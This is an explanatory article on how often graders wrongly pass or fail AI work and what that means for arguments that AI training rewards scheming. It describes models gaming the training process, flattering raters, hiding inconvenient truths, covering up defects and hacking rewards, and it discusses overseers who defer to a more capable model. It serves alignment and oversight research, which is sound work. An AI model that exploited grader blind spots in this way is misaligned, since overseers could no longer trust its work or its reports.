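# Measuring how often overseers misgrade work beyond their own competence

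## Grading errors and how they are counted

Developers train and test AI models by marking their work. The marker may be a paid human rater, a suite of software tests, a program that compares a final answer with an answer key, or a second AI model acting as judge. Whoever or whatever gives the verdict that counts is the model's overseer, and is called a grader when scoring work. Graders make mistakes, which are harder to see when the graders could not have produced the work themselves, as with long proofs or changes to a large code base. Research on misgrading tries to establish how often graders pass wrong work or fail correct work, and on which tasks.

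### How a verdict becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, receives a score for each, and shifts towards whatever scored higher. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide for developers who want to adapt its models this way, describes a platform that samples several responses to each prompt and uses a grader to score each one. According to OpenAI, the score can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, which allows partial credit. The company is now phasing these graders out of its service.

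Training in mathematics and code often grades answers only as pass or fail. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader error, describes the usual calculation. The model answers the same question several times, and each answer is marked 1 or 0. The learning signal for each answer is its mark minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If three of eight answers pass, the average is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each passing answer gets roughly +1.29 and each failing answer −0.77. The update then makes answers like the three passing ones more likely. If one of those three is wrong but the grader passed it, it also gets +1.29. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the model learns nothing from the question.

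This kind of training therefore maximises the probability of acceptance. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, point out that a wrong answer that passes earns the same reward as a right one, so average reward can rise while the model gets worse at the task.

When people give the verdicts, developers usually train a reward model on them and use it to grade at scale. The reward model is a second network that predicts what the raters would say, and it learns their mistakes along with their good judgement. In evaluation, the developer leaves the model unchanged and averages the verdicts into a score to compare models or decide on a release. A grading error then misleads the people who read the score.

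### Checking work that one could not do

A grader who could not solve a sudoku can still check a finished one in a minute. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) gives the usual explanation, which is that producing a solution means searching a vast space of possibilities, while checking one does not. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) names sudoku and 3SAT, a logic puzzle with many conditions to satisfy at once, as problems that are easier to check than to solve. Both have an exact check, but essays and research plans do not. *Rubric Curriculum RL* notes that, without an exact check, picking outputs by an approximate judgement of quality raises their expected quality but guarantees nothing about any one of them.

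In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike says that if another model points to a possible bug, a person can decide whether it is one far more easily than they could have found it. Leike also grants that people are poor at finding all the bugs in a code base. Confirming a bug requires checking only one place, while accepting the whole code base requires being satisfied about every place. In the extreme case, checking is harder than writing the program. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will.

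Factual questions are also a difficult case, because someone who does not know when a treaty took effect is hardly better placed to check a date than to supply one. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites a test in which Qwen-2 models were no better at checking answers than at generating them on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. It also cites other work in which models seemed worse at checking than at generating. The paper does not conclude that models lack a checking advantage on facts in general, and its own experiments on larger models suggest that they have one.

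*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) compared models' skill at writing proofs with their skill at judging them, on 31 problems. Proof-writing skill correlated only weakly with overall judging skill (0.214), but much more strongly with one part of it, rejecting invalid proofs (0.784). Some weak provers reached a respectable overall mark by being lenient, and one of the strongest lost marks by rejecting many valid proofs. The figures are rough because there were only 31 problems, but they give a good reason to count accepted invalid proofs and rejected valid proofs separately.

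### Four measures of error

The false acceptance rate is the number of wrong outputs that the grader passes, divided by the total number of wrong outputs. The false rejection rate is the number of right outputs that it fails, divided by the total number of right outputs. Machine-learning papers mostly call these the "false positive rate" and "false negative rate". Other papers use the medical terms sensitivity, which is one minus the false rejection rate, and specificity, which is one minus the false acceptance rate. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), which tests automated graders on generated answers, uses the same denominators and cautions that a measured false acceptance rate of zero applies only to the cases tested.

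The overall error rate is the number of mistakes of both kinds divided by the total number of outputs. The fourth measure, the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, matters most to anyone who uses the accepted outputs or trains on them.

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 800 are right. The grader passes 30% of the wrong outputs and fails 5% of the right ones. It therefore passes 60 wrong outputs and fails 40 right ones, which makes 100 errors, or 10% of all outputs. It passes 820 outputs in total, of which 60, or 7.3%, are wrong.

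A false acceptance rate of 30% is within the range researchers find. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, one AI judge in Gupta and Joshi's survey passed 33.6% of wrong answers and failed 16.2% of right ones. A rule-based checker passed no wrong answers and failed 10.4% of right ones.

Now give the same grader a better model, and then a harder set of tasks. The figures are expected numbers per 1,000 outputs.

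| | Model right 80% of the time | Model right 95% of the time | Model right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs that the grader passes | 60 of 200 | 15 of 50 | 150 of 500 |
| Right outputs that the grader fails | 40 of 800 | 47.5 of 950 | 25 of 500 |
| False acceptance rate | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| False rejection rate | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Overall error rate | 10% | 6.25% | 17.5% |
| Share of accepted outputs that are wrong | 7.3% | 1.6% | 24% |
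| Pass rate that the grader reports | 82% | 91.75% | 62.5% |

With the better model, the overall error rate falls from 10% to 6.25% because there is less wrong work to miss. The grader is no better at spotting it. This base-rate effect can make a grader look much better than it is. One that passed everything without looking would have an error rate of only 5% in the middle column, lower than that of the grader who reads the work. Its reports would still be worthless. As *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) notes, a judge that accepts every response reports 100% accuracy whatever the true accuracy is.

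In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) found this effect when they had AI models judge one another's answers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with a known key. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but approving every answer would have been right about 80.5% of the time, because GPT-5.5 answered that share of the questions correctly. They estimate that measuring GPT-5.5's accuracy through this judge would take about four times as many human-checked answers as checking a random sample by hand, because the judge's own error rates need measuring first.

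A similar doubt applies to *Hard2Verify* (2025), in which three models checked the steps of their own solutions to hard mathematics problems. Each model graded a larger proportion of steps accurately than it had solved correctly, and *Hard2Verify* treats this as reason for some optimism that checking is easier than solving. But a checker that marked every step correct would be accurate on exactly the proportion that was correct. Exceeding that proportion is therefore a low bar, and the comparison does not show how many of the wrong steps the models caught.

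The last column of the table matters more for frontier work. On tasks where the model is right only half the time, almost a quarter of what the same grader accepts is wrong. An overall error rate from one model or set of tasks therefore does little to predict the rate for another. The two conditional rates, false acceptance and false rejection, carry over better if the new model's mistakes are no harder to spot than the old one's, which is a big assumption.

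The design of a test also limits what it can measure. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, explain that when investigators choose the ratio of sick to healthy subjects, the study cannot directly show the probability that a patient with a positive test is ill. Similarly, an experimenter who gives a grader 100 sound papers and 100 flawed ones can measure the rates of false acceptance and false rejection, but must also know how often real papers are flawed to estimate what share of accepted papers would be flawed in practice.

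If both conditional rates are known, they can be used to correct a distorted score. The reported pass rate equals the true accuracy times the share of right outputs that pass, plus one minus the true accuracy times the false acceptance rate. Choi and colleagues rearrange this to give true accuracy as the pass rate minus the false acceptance rate, divided by the difference between the two acceptance rates. In the first column, that gives (0.82 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30) = 0.80, which matches the true accuracy. Any change in the reported pass rate is 0.65 times the change in true accuracy, so an improvement of 15 points, from 80% to 95%, appears in the grader's report as less than 10.

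### The missing reference standard

Filling in the table requires knowing which outputs were wrong. That knowledge comes from a reference standard, a source of truth better than the overseer's own judgment, and researchers lack one at the frontier. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, describe the general problem as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. A developer that had a cheap and clearly better grader for such tasks would already be using it.

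More data from the existing grader cannot show whether it accepts wrong answers. Moya and colleagues prove this for a pass-or-fail grader that never fails a right answer. They compare a case in which every answer the grader accepts is right with one in which some are wrong. The grader gives the same verdicts in both cases, so training proceeds the same way, and the complete record of prompts, answers, rewards and model updates has the same statistical distribution. No monitor that uses only this record can tell the two cases apart. Telling them apart requires an audit that independently checks some of the accepted answers for correctness.

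The auditor can also make mistakes, and these affect any measured error rate, which is strictly a rate of disagreement with the reference. In the example of 1,000 outputs, suppose the answer key wrongly marks 5% of the right outputs as wrong, independently of the grader's own errors. The key then lists 240 wrong outputs instead of 200. The grader passes 60 of the truly wrong outputs and 38 of the 40 mislabelled ones. Its measured false acceptance rate is 98 out of 240, or 41%, instead of the true 30%, because the 38 correct passes are counted as errors.

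Errors that the grader and the reference share have the opposite effect and lower the measured rate. Suppose the reference is an expert who misses 30 of the 60 wrong outputs that the grader passed. The expert lists 170 outputs as wrong, the grader passed 30 of those, and the measured rate is 18%. If the expert misses all 60, the measured rate is zero.

Pavlou and colleagues describe the same two possibilities in medicine and give an example from the COVID-19 pandemic. A study of chest scans used a single laboratory swab test as its reference and found that the scans flagged 97% of patients who tested positive but cleared only 25% of those who tested negative. Swab tests can miss early infections, so some of the apparent false alarms may have been real cases. The study acknowledged that the 25% figure could be too low and the 97% figure too high.

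Imperfect references are common in AI as well. Among the cases Gupta and Joshi collect, 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a widely used set of programming exercises, are wrong, as are about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a collection of human verdicts on single steps in mathematical solutions. Choi and colleagues point out that calibrating an AI judge on fallible human labels shows how well it agrees with the annotator, not how often it is correct.

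*Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* compares statistical methods used in medicine to correct for errors in the reference. These methods need the reference's error rates, and they assume that the errors of the test and the reference are unrelated once the true state of a case is fixed. That assumption is doubtful in the cases that matter most, because an argument polished enough to fool a rater may also fool the specialist who checks the rater.

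Researchers have four main ways around the difficulty. In a design called sandwiching, they choose tasks that experts can judge and non-experts cannot, let the non-experts oversee the model, and then have the experts assess how well they did. They can also use questions with known answers and withhold those answers from the grader, as Bowman and colleagues did to avoid needing experts. A third method is to plant a flaw in otherwise sound work and see whether the grader finds it. Finally, they can give the same output to several graders and count the disagreements. When two graders reach opposite verdicts, at least one is wrong, but this method misses errors that all the graders make.

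These numbers matter to the theory of scheming, which concerns models that behave well in training as a means to some other end. A model that chooses its outputs for their reward benefits whenever the grader would score a wrong or dishonest output above an honest one. If misgrading increases as models become more capable than their overseers, training may contain more of these divergent episodes and reward that kind of model more often.

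## Why error rates bear on the claim that capability growth multiplies divergent episodes

### Cotra's training-game argument

In 2022 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra argued that, without special precautions, the most straightforward way of building very powerful AI would more likely than not lead to an AI takeover. In her scenario, an imaginary company called Magma trains a single model, Alex, by reinforcement learning on many kinds of hard tasks, with much of the reward coming from human evaluations. She assumed that Magma builds the most powerful model it can, that the method keeps working as the model and the tasks grow, and that Magma takes only simple and obvious precautions against a takeover. She thought events were very unlikely to unfold exactly this way. Her claim about grading concerns the early stage of the scenario, when Alex is still in the laboratory and people can shut it down.

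By this stage Alex understands that it is a model in training and knows a good deal about the people who rate it. Some of those people are wrong about some things, and when Alex knows better, it gets less reward for telling the truth than for saying what they already believe. Cotra asks the reader to imagine the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. If Alex worked out that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would probably get more reward for hiding or softening the discovery than for reporting it. She expects that Magma's engineers would have similar blind spots.

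Alex can also mislead its raters without saying anything false. It could present itself as more hard-working or ethical than it is, or improve the parts of a job that people notice at the expense of the parts they overlook. For instance, it might make Magma's supply chain more efficient from day to day but more vulnerable to a rare and very costly shortage. Cotra calls this strategy "playing the training game", or training-gaming. A model that follows it chooses outputs for the reward they will get in training, regardless of what the designers intended.

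Cotra then considers the obvious remedies. Magma could hire more thoughtful raters, ask Alex to justify its choices, set traps in which lying seems to earn more reward, or correct the reward when it discovers bad behaviour later. She expects these steps to make Alex behave well in everyday situations, but they also change which outputs earn the most reward. Alex would now do best by finding what careful raters miss and working out which episodes are traps. On her account, honesty can earn as much reward as training-gaming only if training contains no situation in which Alex could tell that dishonesty would earn more. Even then, reward alone gives no reason to expect honesty rather than training-gaming.

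The claim is that the more a model understands things its evaluators don't, the more chances it has to benefit from their mistakes. Cotra thought that removing every such chance would take particularly clever training, extraordinary caution, or both. On this view, training contains more divergent episodes as models surpass their overseers. In these episodes, the model can find an output that the grader will probably score higher than the one an aligned model would give.

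Cotra limited the claim to training with basic precautions. A commenter suggested training only on questions whose answers the evaluators are extremely sure of, though this would leave the model with no training on topics where they are unsure. Cotra agreed that such measures would narrow the gap in reward between honest and dishonest strategies. She suggested others, such as giving evaluators AI assistants and checking whether different versions of the model give the same answer to a question, but still expected some gap to remain.

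### A dispute about frequency

Another reader doubted that the gap would matter much. This reader argued that working out what pleases human raters is fairly simple, so a model will learn reliable habits for doing it before it understands its own situation, and those habits will keep working afterwards. Training would then put little pressure on the model to care about reward itself. Developers could create such pressure on purpose, for example by announcing that today the reward is reversed and the model should make people sad. Otherwise, the reader thought, doing what people want and maximising reward would call for different behaviour only because of rare events such as operator error or cosmic rays.

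Cotra replied that the pressure is continuous. She thought that in practically every complex episode a model could score slightly higher by thinking explicitly about the reward and being a little less than forthright, for example by telling evaluators what they want to hear, playing to their political and emotional biases, or covering up small defects in its work. The reader found this mostly convincing.

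The two disagreed about how often honest and best-rewarded outputs differ, and neither offered a count. If this happens about as often as an operator makes a serious slip, a training run might contain a handful of divergent episodes, but if Cotra is right, most of its complex episodes are divergent.

In the *Appendices* to her wider argument, published on the blog Cold Takes, Cotra wrote that simple near-term experiments could hardly change her mind, because the models of the time lacked the creativity and situational awareness to play the training game. Counting a grader's mistakes does not require such a model, because an investigator can give the grader wrong work from any source and see what passes. The results can show how many chances a scheming model would have to get wrong work accepted, though not how it would behave.

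### From grading errors to divergent episodes

Two graders that each give the wrong verdict on 10% of outputs can produce different shares of divergent episodes, so the error rate alone doesn't settle the frequency in dispute. If the first grader errs at random, right answers pass 90% of the time and wrong answers 10% of the time. A model that knows the right answer always does best to give it, so no episodes are divergent. If the second grader holds a false belief about one question in ten, it always fails the true answer to those questions and passes the false one. A model that knows about the belief does better by giving the false answer to those questions, so 10% of episodes are divergent.

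The error therefore has to be predictable, although the model need not predict it consciously. An overseer with a standing false belief rewards the same wrong output every time the question comes up, whereas one who slips at random rewards a different wrong output each time, so the model learns nothing stable.

The misinformed grader makes two mistakes on the same question by failing the true answer and passing a false one. When the model knows the right answer, an episode under pass-or-fail grading is divergent only if the grader makes both mistakes. A grader that failed every answer, true or false, would be unfair, but the model would gain nothing by lying to it. When the model cannot do the task, one false acceptance is enough, because honest work would fail anyway.

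The model must also be able to produce the output that the reviewer would wrongly accept. A reviewer might accept a subtly broken proof that only a very good mathematician could write, but a weak model will never submit one. This is the best reason to expect divergent episodes to rise with capability. It also means that a false acceptance rate measured on a weak model's ordinary blunders may poorly predict how often reviewers accept a stronger model's most persuasive wrong answers.

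Finally, the dishonest output has to score higher on average than the honest one, which is impossible if honest work already gets full marks. Penalties can also remove the advantage. Suppose that honest but incomplete work scores 0.4, while a bluff scores 1 if it passes and -0.5 if the grader catches it. If the grader catches half of all bluffs, a bluff scores 0.25 on average, which is less than honest work scores, even though the false acceptance rate is 50%.

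### An illustrative formula

A simple formula combines these conditions. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Grading is pass or fail, and honest work passes in a share *a* of episodes. In the remaining episodes the model can come up with *k* different wrong outputs, and the grader would accept each of them with probability *f*, independently of the others. The chance that it would reject all of them is (1 − *f*)^*k*, so the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*. The share of divergent episodes is then:

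(1 − *a*) × (1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*)

If honest work passes 80% of the time (*a* = 0.8) and the grader passes each wrong output 5% of the time (*f* = 0.05), it would reject all of 20 wrong outputs (*k* = 20) about 36% of the time. At least one would therefore pass in 64% of the episodes where honest work fails. Honest work fails in a fifth of all episodes, so the divergent share is about 13%. If the model improves until honest work passes 98% of the time, the share falls to about 1.3%.

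The quantity *a* is the pass rate the grader would report for an honest model, so it already includes the grader's mistakes. In the earlier example, where the model was right 80% of the time, *a* would be 0.82.

| Invented case | *a* | *f* | *k* | Divergent share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with one wrong output to offer | 0.80 | 0.05 | 1 | 1.0% |
| Same tasks, model with 20 to choose from | 0.80 | 0.05 | 20 | 12.8% |
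| Same tasks, model that nearly always succeeds honestly | 0.98 | 0.05 | 20 | 1.3% |
| Same tasks, same success rate, more wrong outputs | 0.98 | 0.05 | 100 | 2.0% |
| Harder tasks, more wrong outputs | 0.80 | 0.05 | 100 | 19.9% |
| Much harder tasks, more wrong outputs | 0.50 | 0.05 | 100 | 49.7% |

Greater capability can raise or lower the share of divergent episodes. On a fixed set of tasks, it raises *a*, and the divergent share can never exceed 1 − *a*, however many tricks the model can use. But developers need harder tasks to make further progress, because a model learns nothing from questions it always gets right. Harder tasks hold *a* down while *k* keeps rising, and *f* may also rise if graders find the work more difficult to check.

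Even on hard tasks, the growth levels off. The divergent share grows almost 13-fold as wrong outputs increase from one to 20, but only by about half as they increase from 20 to 100. After that, it can grow much further only if honest work fails more often. Supporting the claim that capability multiplies divergent episodes therefore requires evidence about all three quantities, measured on the tasks developers use at each stage.

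The formula also assumes that the model can identify which of its 20 wrong outputs would pass. If it submitted one at random, it would gain in only 1% of episodes. Training can partly compensate through repeated sampling. With eight different wrong attempts at a question, at least one would pass about a third of the time, and the update would then make that attempt more likely.

Independence is a stronger assumption. If the grader accepts every wrong output on 5% of tasks and none on the others, its average false acceptance rate is still 5%, but trying more outputs no longer helps, and with *a* = 0.8 the divergent share is 1% instead of 13%. If the grader accepts 10% of wrong outputs on half of the tasks and none on the other half, the share is about 9%. A published table would show the same 5% false acceptance rate for all these graders.

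### Partial credit

Under pass-or-fail grading, the model has nothing more to gain once honest work passes. Human ratings and scores between 0 and 1 seldom have such a clear ceiling. An honest report might earn 0.80, while the same report without its least flattering result might earn 0.82. If honest work rarely gets full marks, almost every episode could be divergent in the strict sense. That would make Cotra's estimate much easier to believe, because she was talking about doing a little better in each episode.

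With graded scores, though, a count of divergent episodes means little without the size of the gain. Gaining a full mark in 13% of episodes adds 0.13 to the average reward. Gaining 0.02 in every episode adds only 0.02, even though all are divergent.

Small gains can matter more than this in training, because the usual learning signal is each score's distance from the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a model makes eight attempts, and the four honest ones score 0.80 while the four embellished ones score 0.82. The average is 0.81 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so the embellished attempts get +1 and the honest ones get −1. The signal would be the same if the embellished attempts had passed and the honest ones had failed. Usually the attempts also differ in quality. If that raises the standard deviation to 0.1, embellishment raises an attempt's signal by 0.2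 instead of 2.

Small gains are also harder to measure. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, an experimenter needs about 400 outputs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.02 at the usual 5% significance level. A study large enough to detect a grader passing bad work outright could easily miss the slight, steady advantage that Cotra had in mind.

### How many divergent episodes are enough

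Cotra argues that if training contains any divergent episodes, even just a few, the strategy that earns the most reward overall is to play the training game and watch for them. However, training may not find the best strategy.

The behavioral selection model is an attempt to describe what training finds. Under this model, reinforcement learning increases whatever patterns of thought go along with high reward. Training-gaming does so by definition, so the model predicts that it will spread if it appears and gets more reward than the alternatives. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to the original proposal, acknowledges that the model omits an important factor, namely how an AI's own reflection might change its motives.

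Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026) simulates a model that can fail a task, do it faithfully or hack it, meaning that it gets the reward without doing the task. Faithful attempts earn 0.8 on average, because the model can solve only 80% of the tasks, and hacking always earns 1. In the formula above, this means that *a* is 0.8 and some trick always works, so a fifth of episodes are divergent.

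Each training step in this simulation changes an action's weight in proportion to both how much better it scores than the current average and how likely the model is to try it. If hacking and faithful work start out equally likely, training leads to hacking. If hacking starts out rare, the model first learns to do the task faithfully, but switches to hacking with enough further training. Geodesic notes that the highest-reward action always dominates eventually in the smooth version of the calculation. A second version draws a limited number of attempts at each step, as real training does, so chance affects the outcome. Some starting points that looked safe in the smooth version sometimes led to hacking in the second because the simulated model happened to try it early.

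This simulation supports Cotra's "a few" for a training run of unlimited length, but real runs end, so the size of the advantage matters. Under Geodesic's rule, a trick the model tries once in 1,000 attempts for an average gain of 0.13 is initially reinforced about as much as one it tries once in 100 attempts for a gain of 0.013. If the only choice is between faithful work and hacking, cutting the advantage to a tenth makes the shift from one to the other take ten times as long. A divergent share of 1.3% might therefore never matter in a run where 13% would.

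The simulation also bears on Cotra's point that honesty can at best tie. When two actions earn the same reward, whichever starts out more likely pulls further ahead, because the model tries it more often and so training reinforces it more often. Geodesic finds the same with motives. If aligned and misaligned thinking lead to equally good work in training, whichever is more common at the start comes to dominate, and the model's behaviour in training doesn't reveal which one it was. A tie is therefore better than Cotra suggests if the model is mostly honest when reinforcement learning begins, and worse if it is not. Geodesic presents the simulation as an aid to intuition, not as proof about language models. It has a single task and three actions, and its details depend on one way of representing the model's choices.

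### Many environments at once

Frontier training uses many different tasks, or environments. *Physics of RL*, a 2026 post, uses another mathematical toy model to study the effect of this variety. It sorts attempts into two kinds. In a reward-seeking attempt, the model being trained reasons about how to get reward and acts on that reasoning. In any other attempt, it relies on what the post calls local skill, meaning habits that work in one environment and may not carry over to others.

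The model's expected reward in an environment is the average reward of its reward-seeking attempts and the average reward of its ordinary attempts, weighted by the probability of each kind. The skill gap is the first average minus the second. When the gap is positive, training makes reward-seeking more likely. Both skills also improve, each at its own rate and in proportion to how often the model uses it, and either can eventually reach full reward. Skill at ordinary attempts can therefore improve enough to close the gap before reward-seeking has spread.

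In a single environment where reward-seeking starts out very rare, it can win either if it has a clear advantage at the start while local skill improves slowly, or if it starts with no advantage but improves so fast that it soon gets one.

Transfer between environments changes the result when there are many of them. Learning to reason about the grader in one environment makes the model somewhat more likely to do it in others, and the skills may transfer too. If all the environments are alike, the equations are the same as for a single environment, except that each learning rate increases with the number of environments, and increases faster for whatever transfers better. In one worked case, reward-seeking begins with an advantage and transfers well, while local skill hardly transfers. Adding environments then eventually makes reward-seeking dominate, even if its starting propensity is very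 low. The lower that propensity, the more environments this takes, and the relationship is roughly linear on log-log axes.

The post also simulates up to 10,000 environments that differ from one another, with more transfer between similar ones. The pattern holds as long as reward-seeking has an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as local skill. Because the simulation adjusts the distances between environments to put the tipping points in a convenient range, only the slope of the relationship is informative. The simulation cannot show whether a real training run has enough variety.

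Measured error rates can help estimate one of the quantities in this toy model. Suppose a training-gaming model does honest work whenever that would pass, and uses a trick only when honest work would fail and the trick would succeed. Under pass-or-fail grading, its advantage over an honest model is exactly the divergent share, 0.13 or 0.013 in the examples above. But the skill gap can also have other sources. Thinking about the grader might help a model notice which requirements the tests cover, which would raise its reward without any mistake by the grader. Such thinking might also waste effort that the model could have spent on the task.

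*Physics of RL* lists as unrealistic its assumptions that every attempt is either reward-seeking or not, that transfer from different environments adds up, and that getting better at the task does not help a reward-seeking model. The post describes the last assumption as a bias against reward-seeking. A commenter pointed to an omitted disadvantage of reward-seeking that could offset this bias. If reward-seeking adds only a little to skills the model needs anyway, improving those skills may be more effective than building a separate one. The post suggests testing the assumptions by giving small language models a skill gap and a tendency to think about reward, then checking whether training follows the equations.

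### Habits, reward-seekers and schemers

Even a large share of divergent episodes would not show what kind of model training produces. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes terminal training-gamers, which seek reward for its own sake, from instrumental ones, which seek it as a means to something else, such as later power. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* classes the instrumental kind as schemers and argues that several other motives close to reward-seeking are about as plausible. Models with any of these motives can produce the same output in a divergent episode and receive the same reward. A count of such episodes is therefore evidence about how much training favours gaming over honesty, but not about which motive lies behind the gaming.

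*Reward is not the optimization target* goes further and denies that models trained this way will come to value reward as their main aim. On this view, reward shapes a model's thinking during training, and the result may be a collection of habits that happened to earn reward. A model could exploit its graders' mistakes thousands of times without knowing that it has graders.

The reader who debated frequency with Cotra granted that small opportunities are common, but also asked whether a model would find it easier to learn each one separately or to work them out by reasoning about reward. The reader thought that some would eventually call for reasoning, but that even then a concern for reward might become just one motive among many. Researchers have reported some reasoning about reward in real models, but which approach is easier probably depends on how varied the graders' mistakes are. If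 graders mainly overrate long answers, a model can get nearly all the available reward by habitually writing at length. If they make hundreds of unrelated mistakes, each in a different kind of task, a model that considers what the particular grader will accept has a much larger advantage over one that relies on habit.

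## Sandwiching experiments with non-experts and domain experts

Cotra proposed the sandwiching design in 2021, a year before she set out the training-game argument. The name refers to the model's ability, which is between that of the non-experts who oversee it and that of the experts who judge the result.

### The design

One of her examples was medical advice from GPT-3, a language model released in 2020. Bowman and colleagues explain that the training text of such a model contains far more medical research than any doctor could know, but also outdated findings and uninformed social media posts. The non-experts have to get the model to give only sound advice, and they can't consult a doctor or the medical literature.

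The non-experts can question the model, retrain it or use other tools, but they cannot consult the experts or anything the experts have written. They stop when they are satisfied with the model's performance. The experts then review the result and compare it with a model they supervised themselves. If it falls short, the researchers revise the oversight method and the non-experts try again. The researchers want a method that works on the first attempt, because people overseeing a model that outperforms every expert will have nobody who can check the result afterwards.

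A sandwiching experiment needs a trusted measure of success, such as the experts' verdicts or an answer key. The model must be able to do better than the non-experts at the task, since otherwise they could do the work themselves. The non-experts must also lack something the task requires, such as training, or time or material that the researchers withhold. Finally, simply asking the model must not already produce expert-level answers, because then researchers could not tell good oversight from bad.

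*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the same three roles to software planning. A user without programming expertise asks a model for a product requirements document, which describes what the software should do. The user knows roughly what they want but cannot specify it fully or check the result reliably. An expert who did not help produce the document evaluates it.

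Cotra aimed to test methods of oversight. To get the overseers' error rate from a sandwiching experiment, researchers also have to record the model's original, unchecked answer and whether the overseers accepted it.

### The first demonstration

Bowman and colleagues simplified the design by letting participants talk to the model but not retrain it, and by using answer keys in place of the experts. The model was a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters. One task used MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, many of which need specialist knowledge. The other used QuALITY, which asks questions about short stories of about 5,000 words. Reading a story normally takes 15 to 30 minutes, so the researchers gave participants only five, which forced them to rely on the model.

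Five people worked on each task, answering 100 questions with the model and a different 100 without it. The researchers then dropped one person from each group for scoring too high without the model. The person dropped from MMLU scored 84%, while the others averaged 57%. On QuALITY, the figures were 89% and 49%. Both had outscored the model, and the design requires overseers who are less capable than the model. The researchers acknowledge that dropping them also made it harder to see whether the model's help is sometimes useless.

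| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, choosing the best of 20 written-out lines of reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, votes weighted by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, from published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model scored higher than the model alone and higher than they did unaided. On MMLU, they learned to trust the model's factual claims more than its arithmetic or long arguments. Some asked about each answer option separately, clearing the conversation in between, to check whether the model's answers were consistent. On QuALITY, they asked the model for a quotation that supported the answer, then looked for it in the story.

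Bowman and colleagues did not claim that conversation would be enough to oversee more capable models. Multiple-choice questions are unusually clear-cut, and the model's training data probably included similar ones. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, whereas real overseers would have to work out for themselves whether their method was reliable. The researchers expected participants to learn little about the subject matter from this feedback, and accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the assisted work.

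Some participants believed plausible but false claims by the model because they knew too little to challenge them. Access to the model raised average confidence on MMLU from 54% to 80%. The combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 MMLU answers, and 19% of these were wrong. On QuALITY, 12% of 89 such answers were wrong. These percentages describe only the most confident answers, so they are not false acceptance rates.

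### Knowing the answer or checking it

The improvement on MMLU does not necessarily mean that people were good at checking the model's work. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (*Confirmation Bias*, 2026) reanalysed the conversations and found that longer ones were associated with worse results. People averaged 4.5 turns on questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong, and did best when they did not consult the model. The researchers suggest that participants may have answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. Harder questions probably also led to longer conversations, so the pattern does not prove that questioning the model was useless.

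A rough calculation shows how far this simple strategy could go without any checking of the model's answers. With four options, someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses the rest would get an unaided score of 57.2%. Suppose this person defers to the model instead of guessing, and the model is also right on 57.2% of those questions. The combined score is then 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or about 76%. The people in the experiment scored 75.4%, though the close match may be luck, because the model was probably weaker on questions that people also found hard.

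This person catches the 43% of the model's errors that fall on questions they could answer anyway, and accepts the other 57%. If a better model knows everything the person knows, all its remaining errors fall where the person defers, and the false acceptance rate rises to 100%. Recchia and colleagues also conclude that the strategy stops providing meaningful oversight as models improve. They found no link between conversation length and accuracy on QuALITY, where people couldn't already know the answers but could look up a quotation. The improvement there is better evidence that people actually checked the answers.

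### Two experiments with a model that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues then ran experiments with harder two-option questions, chosen so that people working alone would do little better than chance. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine (mainly surgery) and Lojban, an artificial language based on formal logic. The model was right on exactly 75% of them, so anyone who accepted all its answers would score 75%. Participants knew that the model was right most of the time but not always.

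In the preliminary experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions after talking to GPT-3.5, spending a median of about seven minutes on each question. Half also read two arguments that GPT-3.5 had written beforehand, one for each option. People who didn't read the arguments scored 69%, significantly worse than the 75% the model scored alone. Those who did scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's score.

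The researchers made the main experiment more like serious fact-checking. They hired 106 freelancers in the UK, each of whom answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, participants first estimated how likely each option was to be correct. They then read an answer and explanation by GPT-4 and gave a new estimate. They gave a final estimate after researching the question online for about 20 minutes without generative AI, so each person did about 16 hours of research in total.

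Half of them also received a list of questions that GPT-4 wrote to guide their research into its own answer. One list, for a translation into Lojban, suggested looking up the exact meanings of the two words that differed between the options.

People with the research questions averaged 73% and those without averaged 74%, a difference that was not significant. Accepting every answer unread would have scored 75%. For the twelve problems that GPT-4 got wrong, specialists judged that only 39% of its research questions would help a non-expert find the right answer.

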